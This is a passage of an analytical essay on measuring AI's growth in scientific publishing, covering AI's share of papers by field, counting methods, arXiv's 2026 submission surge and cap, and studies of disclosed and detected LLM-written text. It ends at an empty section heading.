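AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, then slipped to 40.9% in 2024. Over the 11 years it grew by 6.0% a year, a rate that doubles the share in about 12 years. This comparison is cleaner than the one with all science because both numbers come from the same catalogue. If the catalogue adds a large batch of computer science papers, AI and non-AI alike, both counts rise and the share changes little.

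One can recover the total number of computer science papers by dividing the AI count by AI's share, and then subtract the AI papers:

| Year | All computer science papers | AI papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 472,000 | 102,000 | 370,000 |
| 2023 | 581,000 | 243,000 | 339,000 |
| 2024 | 631,000 | 258,000 | 373,000 |

Nearly all the growth in the number of computer science papers since 2013 is therefore in papers that the classifier labels as AI. The number of other papers dipped and then recovered to almost the same level in 2024 as in 2013.

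Some of this must be researchers leaving other subjects for AI, but the same shift could happen even if nobody changed subject. Someone who studied network security with hand-written rules in 2013 may now use machine learning for the same problem, which would move their papers from the last column to the one before it. Stanford HAI notes that many parts of computer science, from hardware to human-computer interaction, now contribute to AI. Because the share rises whether people are working on new questions or using new methods on old ones, it is better evidence of AI's prominence within computer science than of additional research.

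This denominator also hides AI research in other sciences, which is missing from both the AI count and the computer science total.

### Papers per researcher

A field can publish more because it has more researchers or because each researcher publishes more. Dividing the number of papers by the number of researchers separates the two, but the result depends on how one credits papers with several authors.

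Whole counting gives every participant full credit for a paper, while fractional counting divides one credit among them. Stanford HAI gives the example of a paper with three authors, two at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution.

| Recipient of credit | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| Each author | 1 | 1/3 |
| The three authors together | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 2/3 |
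| China | 1 | 1/3 |
| The two countries together | 2 | 1 |

The choice between whole and fractional counting does not affect the world total if each paper is counted once. It matters when people add up the credits of authors or countries. Suppose 300 researchers write 100 papers a year in teams of three, so that each has one paper. If they later still write 100 papers a year but in teams of six, each has two. Output per researcher then doubles under whole counting but correctly stays the same under fractional counting.

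Something similar has happened in science generally. A 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière, quoted by Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, followed more than 40,000 scientists who published their first papers between 1900 and 1998. Over that period, scientists came to publish more papers early in their careers, but they also had more collaborators. Adjusted for co-authorship, their publication rate did not rise overall and mostly declined. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz conclude that science probably grew because there were more researchers rather than because each one produced more.

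The same distortion affects national totals. If a field publishes 1,000 papers every year and the share written jointly by two countries rises from 10% to 40% in a decade, the sum of all countries' whole counts rises from 1,100 to 1,400, an apparent growth of 2.4% a year. NCSES uses fractional counting for national output and whole counting only to measure international collaboration. Stanford HAI uses whole counting for countries, so China's 31% of all papers in NCSES's data is not directly comparable with its 17.8% of AI papers in Stanford HAI's data. The many AI papers whose country is unknown further complicate the comparison.

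The available figures do not allow a sound calculation of output per AI researcher. Stanford HAI puts the number of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520 in 2025. The United States accounted for 7.3% of AI papers in 2024, or about 18,800, which is one paper for every 12 people. If papers of unknown origin are divided among countries in the same proportions as the rest, the ratio rises to one for every seven. Both ratios are too low to be believable measures of productivity, presumably because the headcount includes people who contributed models, datasets or patents and wrote no papers that year. The headcount also excludes China, and it covers only one year, so it shows no trend. These data therefore cannot rule out that the growth of AI papers comes entirely from a larger workforce.

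### Papers per dollar

Research spending is a broader measure of effort than the number of researchers, since it also covers equipment and computing. NCSES puts the world's spending on research and development (R&D) at $3.48 trillion in 2024, or roughly $1 million for each paper in its count. This isn't the cost of a typical paper, because the total includes work that may not lead to a publication. In the United States, businesses carry out 77% of R&D, and much of that is product development.

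The mismatch is worse for AI. American companies spent $28.9 billion on AI R&D in 2021, according to NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, and $37.0 billion in 2022, according to NCSES's table for that year. In 2023 they spent $65 billion, 76% more than in 2022. The number of AI papers worldwide grew 19.7% over the same period, so the number of papers per dollar of this spending fell by about a third.

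The fall in papers relative to spending does not show that AI research has become less productive. The ratio compares papers from the whole world with spending by American companies, and industry wrote only 7.1% of the papers in 2023. Stanford HAI also observes that many industrial laboratories are publishing less often or disclosing fewer details. Dividing by spending removes the effect of bigger budgets, but it leaves out the research that companies don't publish.

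### Why a share has to slow down

AI's share of computer science cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow even if the number of AI papers keeps growing at the same rate. The reason is that AI papers are part of the total. The total's growth rate is an average of the rates for AI papers and other papers, weighted by their shares. Subtracting that average from the rate for AI papers gives

r(share) = (1 − S)·(r(AI papers) − r(other papers))

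If the gap between the two rates stays constant, this is the growth rate of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

The next table extends the trend since 2013, assuming that AI papers grow by 8.8% a year and other computer science papers stay at 373,000. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

| Year | AI papers | AI's share of computer science | Annual growth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
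| 2013 | 102,000 | 22% | 6.8% |
| 2024 | 258,000 | 41% | 5.1% |
| 2034 | 600,000 | 62% | 3.3% |
| 2044 | 1.4 million | 79% | 1.8% |
| 2054 | 3.2 million | 90% | 0.9% |

The number of AI papers doubles every 8.2 years throughout, although the field appears to be slowing down if one looks only at the last column.

The share fell in 2024 because the number of other computer science papers in the catalogue rose by about 10%, faster than the number of AI papers. The limit on the share does not explain the fall, since approaching a limit can slow growth but can't make it negative.

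## The spread of AI methods across scientific fields

Stanford HAI's count of 258,000 AI papers for 2024 covers only computer science, so it misses most papers by chemists, doctors and economists who use AI in their research. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a comparison of three waves of AI in science, counts 828,434 AI papers across all fields for the same year, more than three times as many. Its figure comes from Dimensions, a commercial database that includes preprints.

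The share of all papers counted as using AI is the closest thing in bibliometrics to a diffusion curve for AI. Drawing such a curve requires defining an adopter, a test of adoption and a ceiling, all of which are simple for household car ownership. For AI in science, the adopter can be a paper, a researcher or a whole field, and the test can be a phrase in an abstract or evidence that the researchers ran a model. The ceiling depends on both choices.

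### Research on AI and research that uses it

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) distinguishes three ways a paper can involve AI: developing AI methods, using them to collect or analyse data, and discussing AI, for example in an essay on its ethics. Only the second counts as adoption. Developing a new image-recognition algorithm is research on AI, while a study in which radiologists apply that algorithm to scans is research that uses AI. The two often overlap in engineering, where building an AI application can itself be the aim of the research.

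Other studies count AI papers differently. *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) counts every paper that is "engaged" with AI, whether its authors build, use or criticise it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines AI in six natural sciences and leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most AI methods originate. A paper whose authors only used a chatbot to polish the text would rarely appear in any of these counts.

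### Fields, researchers and papers as adopters

Most research fields had published at least one AI paper decades ago. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 AI phrases compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 1960, 14% of 333 research fields had at least one matching publication. The proportion passed half by 1972, 80% by 1986 and 98% by 2021.

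The share of fields with AI publications follows a diffusion curve with a ceiling of 100%, which it has almost reached. But it measures whether a field has published any AI research more than how much the field uses AI. In 1960, AI accounted for 0.02% of publications, and even at that rate a field with 10,000 papers would be expected to have two on AI. In 1986, more than 80% of fields had AI publications, but AI made up less than 1% of all publications.

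AI's spread looks much faster when measured by the share of researchers using it than by the share of papers. Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 in the OpenAlex catalogue. The share of papers using AI rose 11-fold in geology, the slowest of the six disciplines they studied, and 52-fold in biology, the fastest. The share of researchers using AI rose 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics. Over 45 years, the fastest increases average 9.2% a year for papers and 14% a year for researchers.

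Part of this gap probably comes from how researchers are counted. One AI paper is enough to count each of its authors as an adopter, so the share of researchers who qualify rises with the number of papers each person publishes. If 1% of papers use AI and authors choose their projects at random, a scientist with five papers has a 5% chance of being an adopter, and one with 20 papers has an 18% chance.

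The share of papers is the most informative of the three measures, but its maximum is unknown. Some papers are purely theoretical and have no data for an AI method to analyse, so Castro-Torres and colleagues divide by the number of works that report any research method rather than by all works. For comparison, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy and that 8–11% of papers in computational science rely on supercomputers. If AI is as useful as these older tools, its share could level off far below 100%.

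### AI's share in a common year

Estimates of AI's share of papers vary widely, and much of the disagreement comes from the years each one covers. Hao and colleagues give 0.75%, an average over all papers since 1980, including decades when AI was rare. Hajkowicz and colleagues give 5.3%, an average for 2017 to 2021, and Duede and colleagues give nearly 9% for 2022 alone. Trišović and colleagues cite the two lower figures as evidence of how far apart estimates of adoption can be.

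The two higher figures nearly match when roughly adjusted to the same year. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that the number of AI publications grew by 26% a year over the last five years they studied. If the total number of publications grew by 4.9% a year, NCSES's rate for 2014 to 2024, AI's share grew by about 20% a year. At that pace, an average share of 5.3% over the five years corresponds to 7.4% in 2021 and 8.9% in 2022. Duede and colleagues found almost exactly the same share for 2022 in a different database, Semantic Scholar, using their own list of keywords.

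This conversion isn't possible for the 0.75%, because Hao and colleagues show their yearly shares only in charts. They also used a different method, training a language model called BERT on papers from AI journals and conferences and then using it to classify papers by title and abstract. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 when compared with the judgement of human experts. F1 accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

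Stricter tests of adoption give lower shares even for the same year, as the figures for computer science in 2024 show.

| Papers | Year | Source | What counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 2022 | Duede and colleagues | An AI keyword in the abstract | Nearly 9% |
| All fields | 2022 | Hajkowicz and colleagues, extrapolated | An AI phrase in the title, abstract or keywords | About 9% |
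| Computer science | 2024 | Stanford HAI | A classifier finds an AI topic | 40.9% |
| Computer science | 2024 | Castro-Torres and colleagues | The abstract reports an AI method, among works that report any method | 23.5% |
| Computer science | 2024 | Trišović and colleagues | The authors use or adapt a foundation model | 19% |
| All fields | 2024 | Trišović and colleagues | The authors use or adapt a foundation model | 1.5% |

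Foundation models are large, pretrained AI models that others can adapt to many tasks. The term excludes simpler kinds of machine learning. Trišović and colleagues started from 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models. They then used a language model to judge from the sentences around each citation whether the paper used the cited model, customised it or only mentioned it.

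Castro-Torres and colleagues also used a language model. It extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract, then listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not. They applied this to 227 million works published since 1960, including 143 million from 2005 to 2024. In a check against 911 abstracts that people had labelled, the model found 98% of the works that used AI, and 86% of the works it marked as using AI did use it. Castro-Torres and colleagues write that missed works outnumbered false alarms by about seven to one, but these two percentages imply that false alarms outnumbered missed works.

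### Mentions and use

An AI term in an abstract can refer to a paper's main method, a side comparison or a fashionable theme. According to Trišović and colleagues, 2.5% of papers in 2024 cited a foundation model only as background, while 1.5% used or adapted one. Counting every citation as adoption would have overstated adoption by 160% over the five years they examined.

Counting mentions of foundation models would have overstated how common the models were in science but understated how fast their use was spreading. The share of papers that only mentioned a foundation model rose 13-fold between 2016 and 2024, from 0.19%, while the share that used or adapted one rose 25-fold, from 0.06%.

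*Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the number of papers in *Nature* journals mentioning AI rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, or about 53% a year. In *Nature* itself, annual papers with the term "artificial intelligence" rose from about 50 to more than 700, or 30% a year. These figures come from the publisher's search page. They count a passing remark about AI the same as a new AI method, and they do not adjust for the total number of papers or journals.

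Researchers also have a reason to emphasize AI in their papers. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Researchers may well believe that the AI label attracts citations, though this finding doesn't prove it. Some of the additional papers may also be unreliable. In most health fields, Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate higher retraction rates for works that use AI. In dentistry, for instance, they estimate 0.92 retractions per 1,000 works that use AI and 0.44 per 1,000 works that use other methods.

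Abstracts can also hide AI use. Castro-Torres and colleagues compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*:

| Period | AI use found in abstracts | AI use found in full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 2020–2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |

They conclude that abstracts underestimate AI use but give the right trend over time. AI use did rise in both, but it rose 4.2-fold in the abstracts and only 2.2-fold in the full texts. Taken at face value, about 20% of the papers using AI said so in their abstracts in the earlier period and 37% in the later one. Nearly half of the growth in the abstracts, measured on a logarithmic scale, would then come from authors who use AI mentioning it there more often.

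False alarms in the full texts could also explain the difference, and Castro-Torres and colleagues did not measure them. If false alarms accounted for 3 percentage points in both periods, true use would have risen from 2.6% to 9.4%, or 3.6-fold. *PLOS ONE* is also only one journal, with a bias towards quantitative research. Still, growth rates based on abstracts, as most in this field are, could be much too high.

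### Fields that lead and lag

Hajkowicz and colleagues report shares for individual fields that differ more than twentyfold. The last column gives each share's average growth, which is approximate for the smallest shares because of rounding.

| Field | 1980 | 2000 | 2015 | 2021 | Annual growth, 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.9% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 25.7% | 7% |
| Engineering | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 14% |
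| Physics and astronomy | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 27% |
| Arts and humanities | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 29% |
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 16% |
| Nursing | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Veterinary science | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 18% |

Castro-Torres and colleagues find a similar ranking of fields for 2024. AI methods appear in 10.7% of works in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. The share reaches 10% in neuroscience but is below 1% in education, ecology, and the arts and humanities.

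The two studies disagree about the arts and humanities, where Hajkowicz and colleagues put AI's share at 3.2% three years earlier. Their phrase search also counts papers that discuss AI without using it, which are probably common in philosophy, history and cultural studies. Such a search can make a field appear to be adopting a technology that it is mostly discussing.

A shortage of data may limit the use of AI in some fields. Hao and colleagues found that AI use is more common in topics where papers often mention data or datasets, and that this link strengthened from the machine-learning era to the era of large models. AI use is also concentrated within fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues report that in most fields, the five leading topics' share of AI-based work is about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. If AI methods suit only data-rich topics, their maximum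 adoption will be lower than the total number of empirical papers suggests.

### Whether growth is still exponential

In most fields, the share of works using AI shows no sign of levelling off. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that it at least quadrupled between 2005 and 2024 in all but one of their 46 fields, equivalent to growth of at least 7.6% a year. The exception, control and systems engineering, already had the second-highest share. In 17 fields the share rose more than tenfold, or at least 12.9% a year. The researchers describe recent growth as exponential in nearly every field, with the exception of mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy research.

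Exponential growth at such low shares is weak evidence about the ceiling. If the health sciences' share, at 3.8%, were following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 36% (the figure for microscopy), its growth rate would still be 89% of the initial rate. With a ceiling of 100%, it would be 96%.

Computer science is further along and has been growing more slowly, but a ceiling of 100% can't explain the difference. At shares of 17% to 26%, that ceiling would cut the growth rate by only 17% to 26%, yet the share grew at about a quarter of the rate in physics. Computer science may have a lower ceiling, or it may have done much of its growing earlier.

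Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI's share of computer science papers fell from 3.7% to 1.9% between 1970 and 1980, a decade that included the start of the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. They think another winter is not imminent, partly because AI research is now much larger and more varied. They also point out that more than half of all AI research had appeared in the previous five years, which is normal for exponential growth. At 17% a year, their average for the period before the recent surge, the latest five years always contain about 54% of everything published so far.

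Duede and colleagues also describe growth as exponential, but their long-run rate is modest. AI's share of papers rose by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, or 7.4% a year, doubling every 9.7 years. Even this rate may be too high for AI as a whole, because their keywords describe current methods such as neural networks and largely leave out the rule-based AI common in the 1980s, which makes the starting share too low.

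Hao and colleagues fitted a separate exponential curve to each of three eras: machine learning from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, from 2023. The growth rate rose from each era to the next in all six disciplines. Growth was therefore faster than exponential, whereas growth approaching a ceiling would slow down. But they chose the boundaries from the history of AI, not from the paper counts. A growth rate that rose steadily for 45 years would also have a higher average in each era, so the fits do not show that growth jumped in 2015 or 2023.

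### Growth after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to have caused the rise that Duede and colleagues measured. Hao and colleagues found that, after the release, AI's share of papers at first kept growing at its earlier rate, then grew markedly faster across disciplines. They attribute the delay to the time researchers need to adopt a tool and get results through peer review. Their monthly data end in March 2025, so they observed the faster growth for less than 27 months.

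Scientists' choice of models also suggests that much of the growth up to 2024 had little to do with chatbots. Trišović and colleagues found that models for analysing images still made up nearly half of foundation-model use in 2024, while language models made up 29%. In all fields, the models researchers used were typically at least three years old when the research was published, so the spread of AI in science trails the development of AI by several years.

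*This Time Is Different* makes the strongest case for a break with the past. It fits an exponential curve to the number of papers in each of three waves.

| Wave | Starting years tried | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1995–2005 | 12.5–18.1% |
| Natural language processing | 1995–2005 | 19.4–20.8% |
| Generative AI | 2010–2018 | 33.3–69.2% |

Growth in generative AI papers peaked at about 90% a year in 2023, compared with peaks of about 50% for deep learning and 40% for language processing. The paper concludes that generative AI is spreading through science at unprecedented speed.

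The comparison measures the waves at different stages. A single term, "neural networks", accounts for 95% of the deep learning papers, and researchers had been using it for decades before the fitted period begins. Generative AI starts with almost no papers, and the choice of starting year alone can double its growth rate. A fairer test would compare the waves when each had reached, say, 5,000 papers a year.

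Generative AI accounted for just over 40,000 papers in 2024, or about 5% of all AI papers. Most of the 113,450 papers in this wave are technical, with 84,367 involving the underlying algorithms and only 16,674 involving ready-made tools such as ChatGPT. The tools have spread more evenly across fields than the algorithms, and in the humanities, generative AI papers outnumbered those of the other two waves combined in 2024. However, the search does not distinguish a paper about ChatGPT's effect on essay writing from one that uses ChatGPT to analyse essays.

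More recent figures do not clearly show faster growth either. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 63,547 in 2024. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), also from Stanford HAI, puts AI's share of scientific output at between 5.8% and 8.8%. The 26% increase matches the average annual growth Hajkowicz and colleagues found for all fields in the five years to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The two counts use different databases and cover different fields, so comparing them can't rule out the acceleration Hao and colleagues observed.

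## Papers written with AI and the rise in submissions since 2024

AI can raise the number of papers even in fields that do not study it or use it as a method, because it can write the papers. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft, edit and translate text. Since late 2025, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also run analyses and written up the results. Producing a paper therefore takes less work than it did when Price first used papers to measure science.

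To see what this does to a growth rate, suppose the number of papers equals the amount of research multiplied by the number of papers that authors write per unit of research. Continuous growth rates then add:

r(papers) = r(research) + r(papers per unit of research)

When the last term is zero, papers grow exactly as fast as research. If authors start to split their results into more papers, or to write up minor work they would once have left unpublished, the last term rises and papers grow faster than research. Nobody measures the amount of research directly, so the evidence on which term has changed is indirect.

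### arXiv's doubling in two years

On 1 October 2026, arXiv published its totals across all subjects for three Septembers in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | Annual growth since the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% | About 7.5 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40.1% | About 2 years |

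The continuous growth rate rose from 0.092 to 0.337. If research had kept growing at the earlier rate, the increase of 0.245 would come entirely from more papers per unit of research, and authors would be writing 63% more papers for the same amount of research than two years before. If papers per unit of research had stayed constant, research itself would have nearly doubled over those two years.

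The two-year doubling time depends heavily on the choice of September. Contaldi (2026), a study of arXiv's monthly record, reports that total submissions for January to September rose by 16.6% in 2025 and 30.0% in 2026. This is a 52% increase over two years, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 years. Submissions accelerated during 2026, so the latest months show much faster growth than the year as a whole.

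Submissions grew fastest in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where they rose more than sixfold in two years, according to the account of arXiv's announcement by Avasthi (2026), a critic of the accompanying policy. Contaldi's figures imply that computer science as a whole grew by about 65% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, so Gault (2026) can't be right to attribute the sixfold rise to the whole field.

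Contaldi's figures for cs.AI show growth of 40.5% in 2025 and 42.7% in 2026, which doubles the total, so they don't show a sixfold rise either. Part of the gap could come from comparing nine-month totals instead of single months, and part from different counting rules. Contaldi counts every paper listed in cs.AI, including those whose main category is something else. If arXiv counted only papers with cs.AI as their main category, some of the sixfold rise could come from papers that would previously have gone under machine learning or another related subject. The doubling is the safer figure for the growth of AI research on arXiv.

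### The cap on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Gault quotes arXiv as citing increases in "thin papers of narrow scope", in "salami papers", which split one study across several articles, and in dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

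Submissions rose despite the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. The cap may still have reduced submissions, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

The cap makes the series harder to interpret from October 2026 onwards, because authors can respond to it in several ways:

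- They can share out the submitting. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its co-authors, so telescoper (2026), a blogger and journal editor, expects large collaborations to get round it. The count then stays the same.
- They can wait. Someone with four papers ready in October can hold two until November, which moves papers between months and makes growth look smoother.
- They can combine results that they would have published separately. The count falls although the amount of research doesn't.
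- They can post elsewhere, which lowers arXiv's count and raises another repository's.

Stricter moderation probably has a similar effect. *Monthly Submissions* (2026), arXiv's statistics page, lists 2,980,812 submissions up to 12 March 2026. That total plus the 2,431 articles arXiv had transferred from elsewhere equals the number of articles available on the site, so it appears to exclude papers that moderators rejected. arXiv tightened its rules three times between autumn 2025 and May 2026. In autumn it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January it began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Without these changes, the recorded growth might have been even faster.

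### Where growth departed from its trend

Contaldi's study is itself an example of AI reducing the work that research takes. An AI model collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under the direction of Contaldi, the sole author and a physicist at Imperial College London. The study applies segmented regression to monthly submissions, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays, and finds two changes in the growth rate since the pandemic.

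The first was in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and came from computer science. Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers listed in computer science grew by 24% a year and those listed in cs.AI by 47%. Papers with no computer science listing grew by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields.

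The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after several companies released models for long autonomous tasks. The number of papers outside computer science then averaged 17% above trend until September. The excess was 27% in mathematics, 18% in quantum physics and 9% in astrophysics, while quantitative biology fell 12% below its trend. The AI category, cs.AI, stayed close to its earlier trend, so AI tools did not add a visible burst of papers to the existing boom there, though the mix of important and minor work could still have changed.

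arXiv's rule on review articles and position papers weakens this comparison because it applied only to computer science and began just before the second change. The rule would have lowered the computer science count and so exaggerated the contrast with other fields.

The increase was greatest in fields that rely on formal reasoning and writing and smaller in those that depend on experiments or observations. Growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4.3% in the first nine months of 2025 to 21.6% in the same months of 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Measured against their fitted trends, the two had almost the same excess, but the experimental trend is much noisier. The pattern is consistent with either explanation of the surge, because an agent can't run a particle collider but can help prove a substantial theorem or produce a trivial one.

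Mathematics had the sharpest rise, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi splits it into three parts with an identity:

papers = distinct authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

About two-thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from a larger number of distinct authors. Authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09, which accounts for another 15%, and the remaining fifth or so came from more papers per author. Contaldi concludes that a few prolific submitters are not the main cause in mathematics, although arXiv emphasized them in its announcement. This may help explain why a limit of two papers per submitter did not prevent the October record.

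However, a rise in the number of distinct authors per month does not necessarily mean that more people are writing papers. Suppose every mathematician posts papers at random times, averaging 0.1 a month, and this rate doubles to 0.2. The share who post in a given month rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, while the average number of papers each of them posts rises only from 1.05 to 1.10. Under the identity, additional authors would account for 93% of the growth, although the same people are posting twice as often. Distinguishing new authors from existing authors who post more often requires following authors for a year or more.

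Single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even as the total number of papers fell. AI may be doing work that co-authors used to do, or it may be letting people without collaborators write papers they could not have written before.

The evidence for a surge is weaker in economics. The number of papers was rising long before LLMs, so the useful test is whether growth sped up. On arXiv's economics lists, growth rose from 14% a year in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026. For National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, which only the bureau's affiliated researchers can issue, it rose from 5% to 9%. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* were still below their 2018 peak in 2025. Contaldi reports faster growth, 33.9% in the first nine months of 2026, for a group that also includes quantitative finance.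 These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a two-year average gives little weight to a surge in the last few months.

Anyone repeating such a test has to use the date each paper first appeared. Otherwise, a 2023 paper revised in 2026 would count towards 2026, and recent growth would look much too high.

### Disclosed and detected AI writing

More direct evidence comes from authors who say they used AI. Abrishami (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

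The sixfold rise in four months probably reflects authors disclosing AI use more often as well as using it more. arXiv's threat of a ban, announced in May, may have given them a new reason to declare their tools. Even so, the number of disclosures is smaller than the growth in papers. Contaldi found 79% more mathematics papers in August 2026 than a year earlier, so the additional papers made up 44% of that month's total. If AI accounts for most of the additional papers, many authors are not disclosing that they used it.

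Disclosure is also a poor measure of AI use in other fields. He and Bu (2025) searched the full texts of 164,000 papers and found that only 76 of the 75,000 published since 2023 disclosed AI use. They also found that AI writing had grown about as much in journals with a policy on AI as in those without one.

Text-marker studies look for words and phrases that LLMs use more often than people do. Their estimates are much higher:

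| Papers | Period | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | To September 2024 | Liang and colleagues | About 22% LLM-modified |
| Mathematics and *Nature* journals | To September 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Up to 9% LLM-modified |
| Biomedicine, full texts | End of 2025 | Kobak | 89% show excess LLM vocabulary |
| arXiv, ten groups of fields | 2026 | unslop | About a third read as machine-written |

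*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.12 million papers; the percentages come from Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) used full texts and found LLM writing in 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. unslop (2026), a company that sells an AI-text detector, scored 12,750 papers.

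All these methods require an estimate of how often people would have used the marker words if LLMs did not exist. According to an astronomy study discussed in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), nobody has been able to observe this baseline since November 2022. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40% of papers contain a marker word, every LLM-assisted paper contains one, and 10% of the others would contain one anyway. The LLM-assisted share is then (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 33%. If people have picked up the vocabulary from LLMs, so that 20% of the unassisted papers contain a marker word, the share is 25%.

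A detector also misses some AI text and flags some human text. unslop set its detector's threshold to flag 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT, and reports that the detector catches 85% of academic text written by AI. If it flags a third of new papers, the corrected share is (0.333 − 0.004)/(0.85 − 0.004), or 39%. This correction assumes the detector works equally well in every subject, but it flagged only around 0.7% of mathematics papers, far below the share whose authors acknowledge AI use, perhaps because it can't detect AI writing in text full of proofs.

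Even perfect detection of AI writing would not measure how many additional papers AI has produced. If every biologist used an LLM to polish the same number of papers as before, the share with AI writing would reach 100% but the number of papers would not change. Submissions to arXiv's quantitative biology section fell by 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, despite AI use in the field.

### Whether AI raises an author's output

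It is better to compare authors who start using LLMs with similar authors who do not, as Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did for three preprint servers, leaving out the core AI subjects. They ran a detector of LLM-written text on abstracts, treated the month of an author's first flagged paper as the date of adoption, and compared output before and after. Adopters' output rose, relative to that of non-adopters, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

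The gains in output were larger for people likely to be writing in a second language. The study's preprint, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports gains on bioRxiv of 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the additional papers may therefore report sound research that a language barrier had held back.

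Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that the method produces such gains even when AI has no effect. As in Hao and colleagues' count of researchers who use AI, people with more papers are more likely to count as adopters. If a detector flags each paper with a probability p of 20%, the chance of at least one flag is 20% in a month with one paper and 59% in a month with four. Authors therefore tend to be recorded as adopting LLMs in their busy months. The month before adoption tends to be quiet, because it cannot contain a flagged paper. If an author's monthly output varies at random around an average of μ (following a Poisson distribution), the expected output is μ(1 − p) in the month before adoption and μ afterwards. Output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), a 25% increase when p is 20%, even though the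 author's average output is unchanged.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on arXiv data with flags that have nothing to do with LLM use. Their estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages, are as follows:

| What triggers "adoption" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The LLM detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
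| The LLM detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

They conclude only that this design can't provide distinctive evidence that LLMs affect output, not that LLMs have no effect. Contaldi's totals give another reason to doubt a large effect in those years. If half the authors outside computer science had adopted LLMs between late 2022 and late 2025, and each had then posted 36% more papers, annual growth would have been about 6 percentage points higher, but it stayed near its historical rate. However, these results all concern chatbots, and no comparable study of authors covers the agents that arrived in late 2025.

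### Thin papers or more research

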